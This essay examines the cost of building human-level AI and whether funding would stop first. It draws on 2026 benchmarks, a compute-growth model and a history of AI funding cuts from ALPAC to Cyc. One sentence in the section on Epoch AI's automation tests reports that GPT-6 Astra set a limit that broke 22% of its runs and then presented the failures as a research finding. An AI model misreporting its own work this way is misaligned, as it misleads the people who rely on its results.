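# What human-level artificial intelligence costs to build, how long it takes, and whether the money would stop first

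## What has to be paid for, and the argument that the money will stop

Human-level artificial intelligence, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at a comparable standard. Researchers have estimated when it would arrive and how much it would cost since the 1950s, and governments and companies have funded the attempt in several waves. More than once, funders withdrew before anyone had reached the goal, leading to periods of scarce funding called AI winters. The present wave is large. Wiblin put the industry's investment in AI data centres at perhaps $600 billion for 2026 alone in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*

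Some people expect this wave of AI to end as earlier ones did, because they think the last stages of building human-level AI will cost more than anyone will pay before it arrives. This is the funding argument. Whether it is right depends on where the threshold for human-level AI lies, which costs are counted, and how much progress a given sum buys.

### Where the line runs, and where AI stands

The cost of building AGI depends on how it is defined, and definitions differ. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, defines it as AI that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. Others set a lower standard. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman thought AGI had arrived. Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that the academic Ethan Mollick called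 a later model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI". If Brockman is right, AGI has already been paid for, and the money can no longer run out before it is built.

The best support for his reading comes from mathematics. 80,000 Hours reports that in October 2026 AI solved hundreds of important problems, many of them open for decades. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Zvi's *AI #196* adds that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Software supports his reading almost as well. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* relays Anthropic's account of an experiment in which Fable 5.2 started from an empty folder, coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate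 agents for eight days, and produced an operating system that boots on a laptop.

A computer can check proofs and programs, so a model can attempt thousands of such problems in training and learn from every success. Much ordinary work can't be checked this way, and AI's record on it is much weaker. Wiblin's July review describes a café in Stockholm where the firm Andon Labs had installed an AI as manager. The AI ordered 120 eggs although the café had no means of cooking them, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

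The models have improved since then, and on some paid work by a lot. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real projects from freelancers on Upwork, including logos, reports, sound effects and architectural models. Trained reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. In October 2025 the best system produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a record of 15.8% in July 2026, and Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November. The runner-up reached 21.3%, so most of the latest rise comes from one model.

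Even a score near 100% would leave some kinds of work untested, because the index leaves out physical labour, dealings with clients and work whose results take a long time to show. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in this index and two similar tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high marks would not mean that AI could take over whole digital professions.

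Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, gave models some of the group's regular tasks, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the standard on average, and that all of their outputs would have been sent back for revision or thrown away. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models under test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the next generation in November and found that none of the six models met the standard for an employee.

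Evidence from inside the AI companies points the same way, though the size of the effect is harder to judge. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. In September 2026 the best models had time horizons of more than 16 hours at 50% success and about three hours at 80%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google released about their staff's use of AI, and found 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward correction for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He estimates a 33-fold gap between benchmark-based estimates and OpenAI's real work. Some of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to the material, and an expert in it might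 need only a tenth as long. Adjusting for this would leave a gap of about threefold.

So the same models prove famous theorems and fail at a researcher's ordinary week of work. The cost of human-level AI is already known if proving theorems is enough to qualify, but unknown if the system has to be able to run the café. That cost may be high, because learning from each attempt takes more time and computation when results take months to appear and are hard to grade. The definition also sets no limit on price, so a system that matched an accountant at ten times an accountant's wage would count as human-level AI even though hardly anyone would use it.

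### Four bills

Figures for "the cost of AGI" range from millions of dollars to trillions, partly because they refer to different things.

The smallest cost is usually the training run, the one-off computation that produces a model. People measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations a chip performs. 80,000 Hours estimates that the final run for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost about $40 million in computing. It also estimates that a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly a thousand times larger than GPT-4's, would cost about $6 billion around 2028.

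A laboratory's whole research budget is larger than the cost of the final training run, because it also covers failed experiments, smaller trial runs, data collection and years of salaries. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave $6 million as the cost of the final run for its V3 model. The full cost of building the model was much higher, though many readers took the $6 million to be the total. OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 by March 2025 gives some idea of how these costs rise.

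The data-centre cluster for that $6 billion run would cost around $60 billion. The run costs less because it occupies the cluster for some months, while the owner keeps the cluster for years and uses it to train other models and serve customers. Adding the two figures would count the same chips twice.

The last cost is inference, which means running a finished model, and it recurs every time anyone uses the model. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens of output, where a token is a word or part of one. Writing a letter at that price is cheap, but OpenAI's models produced over 100 billion tokens while solving one of the Millennium problems in mathematics, and 100 billion tokens would cost $4 million at Fable's list price. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks.

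Running costs also vary widely between models of similar ability. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures from a test of professional work, in which GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. OpenAI ran Fable at its most expensive setting and Astra at a lower one, so the true cost gap is probably smaller. Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* mocked one of the company's cost charts for that choice.

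Funding could stop for any one of these costs and continue for the others. Investors might finance a training run and then find that no customer will pay for inference. Or customers might pay for existing models while nobody finances the next cluster.

### How money turns into progress

More money buys more compute, the calculations that train or run an AI system. Two other things raise the yield. Price-performance is the amount of computation a dollar of hardware buys, and it improves as chips do. Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same result with less computation. Physical compute multiplied by the gains from better methods gives effective compute, and its yearly growth is a simple product:

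growth of effective compute = growth of spending × growth of price-performance × algorithmic progress

If human-level AI needs *R* times today's effective compute, and the three factors multiply effective compute by *s*, *p* and *a* each year, the wait in years is log *R* ÷ log(*s* × *p* × *a*).

In a hypothetical case, the goal needs 1,000 times more compute than today's largest training run, which costs $1 billion. The yearly rates come from real estimates. 80,000 Hours estimates that spending on training grows 2.5-fold a year and that algorithms improve 3-fold. Wiblin estimates that the cost of a given amount of compute has fallen by about 30% a year over the past decade, so price-performance grows about 1.4-fold a year.

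| Spending | Algorithmic progress | Years to 1,000-fold | Cost of the last run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | None | 5.5 | $156 billion |
| Flat | None | 20.5 | $1 billion |
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 2.9 | $15 billion |
| Flat | 3-fold a year | 4.8 | $1 billion |

A halt in spending growth would delay human-level AI by 15 years if algorithms don't improve, but by less than two years if they do. The training run needed to reach it would cost $156 billion without better algorithms and $15 billion with them, so a spending ceiling of, say, $50 billion would block it only in the first case.

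The three factors affect one another, although the estimates above treat them as independent. Researchers need compute to test new methods, and they need more colleagues to keep up the same pace as the easy discoveries run out, so algorithmic progress slows when budgets grow more slowly. If it dropped from 3-fold to 1.5-fold a year once spending went flat, the wait in the last row would grow from 4.8 years to 9.3. Spending also affects price-performance. Wiblin says the rent for the H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026 because demand had outgrown supply. A drop in investment might make chips cheaper, which would slightly reduce its effect on progress.

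AI may be making algorithmic progress less dependent on budgets by doing some of the research itself. METR investigated this at Anthropic. According to Zvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities have advanced at about twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, and that AI's own contribution probably accounts for most of the gain. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If METR is right, progress could continue for some time on a flat budget, whereas the economists' finding would mean that much of the speed-up itself came from higher spending.

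### The argument in four premises

The funding argument needs all of the following to be true:

1. Each later stage of the work costs more than the one before it.
2. Willingness to spend, the most that funders would pay at a given time, has a ceiling.
3. Interim revenue, the income from AI that falls short of human level, does not raise the ceiling fast enough.
4. Human-level AI lies beyond what money under the ceiling can buy.

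80,000 Hours roughly estimates that each generation of models so far has cost ten times as much to train as the last. Costs would stop rising if better methods made the next stage cheaper faster than its requirements grew, or if AI took over enough of the research to make discoveries cheap.

Few people dispute that spending on AI has a limit, since nobody can spend more than the world produces, but they disagree about how high it is. 80,000 Hours estimates that another hundredfold increase in scale beyond the clusters planned for 2028 would cost trillions of dollars. That is more than the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme, but comparable to the building of the railways, so there is a precedent for spending on that scale. The argument that the money will stop would also matter less if something else ran out first. 80,000 Hours regards the supply of chips as the bigger obstacle, and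 a shortage of chips would slow the work however willing investors were.

Revenue earned along the way could raise the limit on spending. To do so, the money left over after serving customers, plus whatever investors will advance against future income, has to grow as fast as the bill for the next stage. Revenue at the leading AI companies has more than tripled each year since 2022, while training spending has grown 2.5-fold a year. If both rates held, the premise that the money will stop would be false. The argument for that premise assumes that revenue will flatten. AI might master every task with a checkable answer but remain only a tool for other work. Sales would then stop growing once AI had taken over the checkable work, free models would catch up and reduce profits, and investors would have less reason to pay for another round.

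Nobody can tell from financial accounts whether the goal is out of reach, because nobody knows how much compute human-level AI requires. The premise that it is out of reach is false if the requirement turns out to be modest, and already false for anyone who accepts Brockman's definition.

Even if all four hold, spending would stop growing but continue at the ceiling. Suppose, in the invented case, that funders stop at ten times today's spending and then spend that much every year. The thousandfold increase would take 3.2 years with steady algorithmic progress and 13.7 years with none, compared with 2.9 and 5.5 years without a ceiling. To end the work, funders would have to withdraw their money, as they did in the AI winters.

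## The cuts of 1966 to 1974 in the United States and Britain

Funders first pulled back from AI about ten years after the field got its name. The US government largely stopped paying for machine translation after 1966, and its defence research agency began to demand military uses from about 1969. Britain's main funder of university science lost confidence in AI in 1973. Popular histories call 1974 to 1980 the first AI winter, though one historian thinks no such winter took place. The term "AI winter" comes from a warning two researchers gave in 1984.

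### What researchers asked for and promised

In August 1955 McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer project at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) called for ten people to spend two months studying how machines could use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. The four expected a "significant advance" on at least one of these by the end of the summer. They budgeted $13,500, most of it for salaries of $1,200 for each of six academics and $700 for each of two graduate students. (The listed items add up to only $13,000.) The foundation's officers had doubts and granted $7,500, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing.

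The four estimated the cost of one summer's work but not of reaching the goal itself. They wrote that the computers of the day might be too slow and small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but that the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of them. On that view, AI needed ideas far more than hardware, and ideas cost little. They were less confident about dates than their reputation suggests. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, one of the four, wrote that he couldn't tell "how many years or generations" it would take to make a machine show originality.

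In 1960 Herbert Simon, who had helped to found AI research at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that machines would be able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years. That meant something close to human-level AI by 1985 at the latest. The historian Thomas Haigh quotes the prediction in his 2023 Communications of the ACM column, *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*. As late as 1972, respected scientists wrote to the mathematician James Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence might arrive in the 1980s and that machines might surpass people by 2000.

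From 1962, the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), provided most US funding for AI. One project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, or roughly $770,000. J.C.R. Licklider, who ran the agency's computing office, believed AI would be central to advanced military command systems. He and his successors funded a few well-connected laboratories without competitive review and without asking for specific results.

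### Machine translation, 1966

The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation paid for translation research because they wanted to read Russian science. After about a decade they asked for outside advice, and in 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) put the government's spending at some $20 million over ten years. According to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), that sum also covered computer equipment, work abroad and the committee's own expenses, and spending on translation research in the United States was probably $12–13 million.

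The committee judged the research mainly as a way to get cheaper or better translations, and by that standard it had failed. Some programs printed every meaning of an ambiguous Russian word, so a list of seeds included "onion/bow". In one test, people who read unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The air force therefore paid editors to correct the output, which brought the cost to $36 per 1,000 Russian words. Its own translators cost $40 and outside contractors $33, while a government service that employed freelancers charged $16 per 1,000 words of English and did better work. Correcting the text and assembling the pages made up more than 70% of the cost of machine translation, so a cheaper computer would have saved little.

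Machine translation could also save little money. The government spent about $13 million a year on translation, and the whole country perhaps $22 million. The freelance service had 4,000 translators under contract and needed only about 300 in a typical month. Even a perfect, free program could not have saved the government more than it already spent on translation, which limited how much it made sense to spend on inventing one.

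ALPAC still wanted the underlying science to continue. Its chairman, John Pierce, proposed $2.5–3 million a year for computational linguistics, more than the agencies had been spending each year on machine translation. One of the experts it consulted, Victor Yngve of MIT, thought that programs would translate well only once they understood the text, and nobody could say when that would be. His view was almost the reverse of the funding argument. He thought the research might take very long, but he expected translation to be affordable if it became possible at all, because computers were improving so fast.

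Substantial US funding for machine translation stopped for about twenty years. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science*, found only a few American institutions still working on it. The committee's report was not the only cause, since Hutchins shows that projects at Harvard and two other universities had ended before it appeared, while one at the University of Texas lasted until 1975. Hutchins also criticizes the committee for comparing the output of general systems, some of them experimental, with that of a 1954 demonstration program built for a small set of sentences. A more serious fault in a review of costs and benefits was that the committee considered only the US government's need for translations of Russian texts. International business might have wanted much more translation, and that larger market would have justified spending more on research.

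### DARPA changes its terms, 1969 to 1976

The next withdrawal of funding had more to do with politics than with any judgment about AI. During the Vietnam War, members of Congress worried that the armed forces had too much power over university science. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 limited the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to the military. Haigh instead points to a 1973 law that applied to ARPA. In either case, the rule covered every field, and AI researchers had to start justifying their work on military grounds.

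How much money they lost is uncertain. The National Research Council concluded that DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "diminish much", although the agency asked for more reports and more tangible results. The roboticist Hans Moravec, however, told the writer Daniel Crevier that people at DARPA had talked of teaching some researchers a lesson by cutting contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing. Moravec was recalling talk, and the council relied mostly on published accounts and interviews, so neither version is based on DARPA's own budget records.

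DARPA's speech programme is better documented. In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who then ran the computing office, wanted a system that could understand 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His advisers proposed an easier target of 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and planned to continue for another five. At the end of the first five years, a Carnegie Mellon system called Harpy came closest to the target and may have beaten it. But nobody had settled in advance exactly how to test the systems, and some of DARPA's managers concluded that the programme had failed, so the agency cancelled the second five years.

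The research later proved valuable. James and Janet Baker, two students in the Carnegie Mellon group, had tried recognising speech from statistics, such as how often one word follows another, while most of their colleagues relied on grammar and context. They took the method to IBM, where their program needed about an hour to decode a single sentence with a 1,000-word vocabulary. In 1997 their own company sold a program for ordinary personal computers that recognised continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. DARPA had resumed funding speech research in 1984 and some of its money went to the Bakers, but they also needed much faster computers. Had the agency paid for the second five years, it might have got better methods sooner, but it would still have had to wait for computers fast enough to run them on a desktop.

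### The Lighthill report, 1973

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and its chairman wanted an outsider's opinion. He chose James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, who spent two months reading and talking to researchers. According to John McCarthy's review of the resulting survey, the chairman, Brian Flowers, requested it. Haigh writes that the council commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the country's most important centre for AI. Even if Haigh is right, Lighthill's evidence has to be judged on its merits.

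The *Lighthill Report* (1973) approved of automating particular jobs and of using computers to study the brain. It objected to the research that was supposed to join the two, which tried to build robots and programs with general intelligence. It said a general-purpose problem solver seemed "as remote as ever" after 25 years.

The main reason he gave was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem grows. Suppose a program looks for the right order in which to stack some blocks by trying every order, a million a second. Five blocks can be stacked in 120 orders and ten in 3.6 million, which the program can try in under four seconds. Fifteen blocks would take it 15 days, and twenty would take about 77,000 years. A computer a thousand times faster would still need 77 years for twenty blocks.

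Programs could avoid the combinatorial explosion only by skipping most of the possibilities, and Lighthill judged that they managed this only when people had supplied detailed knowledge of the problem. His main example was chess. Computer manufacturers had put considerable resources into it because beating a strong player would be good advertising, but the best programs played no better than an experienced club amateur, and they relied on human players' knowledge to judge a position. He admired a recent program by Terry Winograd that could hold a typed conversation about blocks on a table. But a large computer could only just run the program, and slowly, and he expected the explosion to defeat any attempt to extend it to wider subjects.

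Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied in the same volume that Lighthill had misdescribed the general research. He argued that it had its own aim, to discover the principles behind intelligent behaviour, and that the two kinds of work Lighthill approved of would struggle without it. Sutherland had a point, because Lighthill himself granted that programming languages developed for AI had proved useful well beyond it. But Lighthill was more accurate about timing than his correspondents. He reported that most people studying the subject did not expect programs that could learn and handle broad knowledge before the end of the century, and no such programs had arrived by then.

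Lighthill made no costed recommendations. He left the decisions to the council's committees and predicted that general AI would lose prestige, and then money, as it kept missing its aims. The editors of the online edition of Lighthill's report describe a "massive loss of confidence" among British academics and at the council that lasted almost a decade. In the usual account, the government then ended its support for AI at most universities, and research continued at only a few, including Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex.

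### Whether there was a first AI winter

Haigh accepts that some laboratories suffered in the 1970s but denies that the field did. His best evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American society for computing. The group had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The parent society grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. AI's main international conference drew nearly 1,000 people in 1977, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared more and more often in books throughout the decade.

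He attributes the gloomier story to the researchers who told it. ARPA had given its large, informal contracts to a handful of laboratories, so any cuts fell mainly on them, and their researchers also gave the big lectures and wrote the memoirs. He doubts that Lighthill's attack on one controversial laboratory set off an international collapse. In his next column for Communications of the ACM, he dates the real AI winter to the end of a government-funded boom in the 1980s.

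Haigh's two data series are good evidence about interest in AI but much weaker evidence about money, because neither measures funding and joining a society costs a researcher very little. Membership could triple while the few expensive projects lost their grants. The American cuts also suggest something milder than a collapse, since translation research lost perhaps $2 million a year and speech research $3 million. Britain fits the idea of a winter best, because one council's loss of confidence affected most of the country's AI research.

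### Why the money stopped

None of the reviewers complained that the last stage of building human-level AI would cost too much. ALPAC compared translations by price and quality, and DARPA's managers argued over a test. Lighthill came closest, since nobody could pay for 77,000 years of computing, but he thought the methods were wrong and didn't suggest that a richer funder than Britain could succeed with them.

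The goal was also much further away than the optimists thought. Training GPT-4, which fell well short of human level, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A computer performing a million operations a second would need more than 600 billion years to do the same. Other methods might have needed fewer operations, but no budget available in 1973 could have bought human-level AI with the method that has since worked best. We therefore can't tell from the cuts whether funders would leave when the goal was close.

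The cuts show how vulnerable a field is to losing its funding when it has little to sell. Haigh thinks AI depended on a few government agencies mainly because it produced nothing with clear commercial potential in its first decades. Speech recognition was a partial exception, and IBM kept funding it after DARPA stopped.

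## The national programmes of the 1980s and the Cyc project

AI became a commercial product in the 1980s, when companies bought expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions. Japan, the United States and Britain all started large AI research programmes in 1982 and 1983. Within about ten years the market had collapsed and the three governments had shifted to other priorities. Cyc, an American project to write down common sense by hand, began around the same time as the national programmes and kept its funding for some forty years, but it didn't produce human-level AI either.

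### The boom in expert systems

An expert system applies rules such as "if the infection has these signs, suspect this organism". To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviews a specialist, writes down rules and runs them on test cases. When the program gets a case wrong, the engineer finds the rule responsible and asks the specialist how to correct it. According to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who pioneered the method, thought a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's judgment.

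The most famous example was XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to turn customers' orders for its VAX computers into factory instructions. The first version had only 480 rules, and it shortened delivery times by months. By 1985 companies around the world were spending more than a billion dollars on AI, most of it on in-house departments. New firms sold them software, advice and Lisp machines, expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the programming language most American AI researchers used.

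### Three governments

Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982. The ministry wanted computers that could reason from stored knowledge and understand ordinary language, and it allowed ten years to develop them. Feigenbaum used the Japanese plan to argue for public money in the United States. He warned that Japan would overtake the country in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, and he called for "a kind of space shuttle program" in his own field. He co-founded three companies, so he had a financial interest, but many politicians already believed that computing would soon matter more to an economy than traditional manufacturing.

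DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, tied a plan for intelligent machines to President Reagan's military build-up and to worries in Congress about Japan. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, report that many veterans of the resulting programme gave a different reason for it, that chips and computer designs had improved enough to put AI within reach. Both reasons probably counted, but rivalry explains the timing better, because chips had been improving steadily for two decades, whereas all three governments committed their money within about a year of one another. Britain, which had funded little AI since the Lighthill report, set up the Alvey programme in 1983.

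| | Fifth Generation (Japan) | Strategic Computing (United States) | Alvey (Britain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable | Ten years from 1982 | Ten years from 1983 | Five years from 1983 |
| Money | About ¥50 billion ($400 million) | About $1 billion on top of existing research | £350 million ($530 million), part of it from industry |
| Goal | Computers that reason from knowledge and understand language | Machines that see, hear, speak and think like a person | Competitive British computing, with AI as one field among several |
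| Result | Working prototypes that found few users | Better computers and some useful software, but no machine intelligence | Research and industrial partnerships, but no full second phase |

Only the American programme aimed openly at something like human-level AI. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, drew the plan as a pyramid, with shared chip-making facilities at the base, then better chips, faster computers, AI software and, at the top, machine intelligence. The finished machine would carry out ten billion instructions a second. DARPA also promised the armed services something they could use along the way. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, air force pilots would get a computer assistant, naval commanders software to help them run a battle, and the army vehicles that drove themselves.

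The plan assumed that the AI methods of the early 1980s would work on a large scale once computers were fast enough. But the planned computer was far too slow for the method that later succeeded. It would have taken about 63 million years to train GPT-4, and a thousand of them working together would have taken 63,000 years. *ARPA and SCI*, Gwern's review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that it was too early for many of the programme's goals, and these training times support that view.

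### The warning of 1984

Some of the older researchers felt that the American AI association's 1984 conference was like a trade fair. At a panel there, Drew McDermott of Yale described a "worst case scenario" for the next five years. Strategic Computing would collapse when its vehicles failed to drive themselves, the Fifth Generation would make no progress, every start-up would fail, and large companies would lose interest. Nobody would be able to raise money for AI, and researchers would rename their projects to hide the connection. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) contains a transcript of the discussion, in which McDermott says that some people already called this condition the "AI Winter" and that he didn't think it very likely.

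Roger Schank, also of Yale, worried about big companies and called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". Firms such as Exxon and Texas Instruments had set up AI groups, often staffed with people who had only read a book on the subject. When those groups disappointed, he said, the companies' presidents would complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense, and the government would listen because big business had so much influence over what was in fashion there. Popular accounts instead have the panel predicting that pessimism would spread from researchers to the press and then to funders.

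John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had designed XCON, doubted that disappointment would lead to cuts. He thought customers with inflated hopes would learn what the technology could do and keep paying as long as some of the systems helped them. When someone in the audience asked for successes other than XCON, McDermott named several but couldn't say how much money any of them saved. Ron Ohlander, DARPA's representative, expected some of the companies to fail and the government to keep paying. He argued that public funding was hard to start but usually lasted for a while once started.

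Schank also said that someone at DARPA had told him the agency had more money for science than there were scientists to fund, because companies had hired too many of them and DARPA couldn't raise academic salaries to compete. This counts against the idea that AI was short of money.

### How the boom ended

The market for Lisp machines collapsed first. By 1987 ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun could run Lisp well enough, and they cost less. An industry worth about half a billion dollars lost most of its customers in roughly a year. AI software worked as well as before and was now cheaper to run, which helped users but ruined the firms that depended on selling special hardware. The prototypes from Japan's project worked, but they too had to compete with general-purpose computers that improved every year.

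Expert systems lasted a little longer. Their weakness was the cost of upkeep, because the rules had to be revised as products changed. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. Haigh reports DEC's boast that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year, but other accounts give XCON's savings as $40 million over six years, or less than $7 million a year. If each of the 59 cost the company $100,000 a year (an invented but reasonable figure), upkeep came to $5.9 million a year, which would leave a large profit on Haigh's figure and almost none on the other.

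Few other companies could do even that well. Companies had bought the software to save on experts, then found that they needed AI specialists, who were scarce and expensive, to maintain it. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which also came out of university and industrial laboratories, earned their inventors the Turing Award, and reached the market through start-ups. Almost every large company came to use relational databases, and Oracle grew rich on them. So investors' impatience can't fully explain why expert systems failed. Most customers who tried them found them too much trouble.

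DARPA's money for AI shrank at about the same time. The agency had seven directors between 1983 and 1993, counting one acting director, and its main computing office had five heads between 1983 and the end of 1989. Each newcomer inherited a plan that needed ten years of steady coordination. Jack Schwartz, who took over the office in November 1987, cut AI research severely. He thought DARPA should "surf" technologies that were already gathering speed, and he didn't believe AI was the next wave. The agency gave up its main self-driving vehicle at the end of that year, although work on speech recognition was going well. General budget cuts also contributed to the decline in AI funding.

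DARPA moved the money to supercomputers for scientific calculation, so it did not run out altogether. The historians Roland and Shiman conclude that the agency's leaders chose to "sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet" instead of ending it openly. DARPA commissioned their book but withdrew its support before they had finished. They never got full access to the agency's records and relied partly on interviews and on papers that former staff had kept at home, so they probably know more about the managers' arguments than about exactly how DARPA spent each dollar.

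One of the largest returns came after the cuts, in 1991, when the US military used an AI program called DART to plan the movement of troops and supplies for the Gulf War. DARPA later said that the savings had more than repaid its thirty years of spending on AI. DARPA had an interest in justifying its own budget, but if the claim is even roughly right, the agency cut back just before its AI research began to repay its cost.

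Drew McDermott's worst case had largely come true by about 1990. Senator observes in *Implications for AI Research* that commercial hopes drive the booms in AI but the busts also damage research funding, which fits Schank's fear better than John McDermott's confidence. The slump was not worldwide. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. In the United States, the Cyc project, which had a very ambitious goal, continued almost undisturbed.

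### Cyc

Douglas Lenat had written programs that made discoveries in mathematics. They found interesting ideas for a while and then stopped, and he decided that they needed much more knowledge of the world. In 1984 he began to provide it at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium that American companies had set up in Texas to meet the Japanese challenge. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued that expert systems were brittle because a program that knew only about blood infections had no other knowledge to use when it met something unexpected. A person in that position uses common sense or a comparison with another subject, and Cyc was meant to be able to do both.

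The Cyc team worked from encyclopedia articles, but it mainly wanted the knowledge that an encyclopedia leaves out. One of its examples was the pair of sentences "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader infers that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. To make the same inference, a program needs to be given the facts that people react only to events they are aware of, that they can't be in two places at once, that news of famous people travels, and that enemies take an interest in each other. A short article on coke, the fuel, required dozens of new entries, including the fact that half a piece of coke is still a piece of coke.

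Each concept had a record called a frame, with named slots for its properties. Because the frames had a common structure, Cyc could look for analogies between them. If it had stored both the idea that fighting a disease is like fighting a war and a rule about sending infiltrators into an enemy army, it could suggest writing a similar rule for medicine. Each addition would become easier as the knowledge base grew. Once people had primed what Lenat called the "knowledge pump", Cyc would learn by reading for itself.

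The plan included unusually clear tests. The team expected the number of new common-sense entries per article to fall from dozens to about 0.1 after the first few thousand articles, because most of the common sense would already have been entered. It also aimed to represent at least one article of each of about 400 kinds. Lenat and colleagues wrote that if this goal was still out of reach after a few years, it would be time to rethink the whole project.

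In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. Some accounts give his estimate as 350 person-years. He described the project's progress in a 1995 article, *CYC*. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes totals for the whole project from an essay by Yuxi Liu, who searched Cyc's archives.

| | Lenat's plan, 1985–86 | Reached by 1995 | Total over four decades |
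|---|---|---|---|
| Time | About 10 years | 11 years | About 40 years |
| Work | 1,000–2,000 person-years | About 100 person-years | About 2,000 person-years |
| Rules or assertions | 250,000 | About 1 million | About 30 million |
| Cost | No figure | No figure | About $200 million |

These numbers are fairly consistent. Two hundred million dollars for 2,000 person-years is $100,000 per person-year, a plausible price for skilled staff and their computers. Haigh writes that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC, but the $500 million figure can't be right for Cyc alone. About 400 people worked at the whole consortium, and only a few dozen of them worked on Cyc. Spending $500 million on the 100 person-years that Lenat reported in 1995 would also have meant $5 million per person-year.

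Lenat was therefore roughly right about the effort, if his higher estimate is correct, but wrong about what it would achieve. By 1995, after a tenth of the work or less, Cyc held four times as many entries as he had planned, although the comparison is slightly inexact because some entries were simpler than rules. Cyc had met his target for size but had not begun to learn from reading, and it still had not after the staff added another 29 million entries.

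### Why forty years of funding were not enough

MCC's member companies paid for Cyc's first ten years. When the consortium began to break up in 1994, Lenat moved the project to a new company, Cycorp. Military and intelligence agencies probably provided about half of Cycorp's income until 2010, and since 2016 all of it has come from commercial customers. The project cost an average of about $5 million a year over four decades, which a few contracts could cover. So funders could keep paying without believing that human-level AI was near, and the AI winter of the late 1980s did Cyc little harm.

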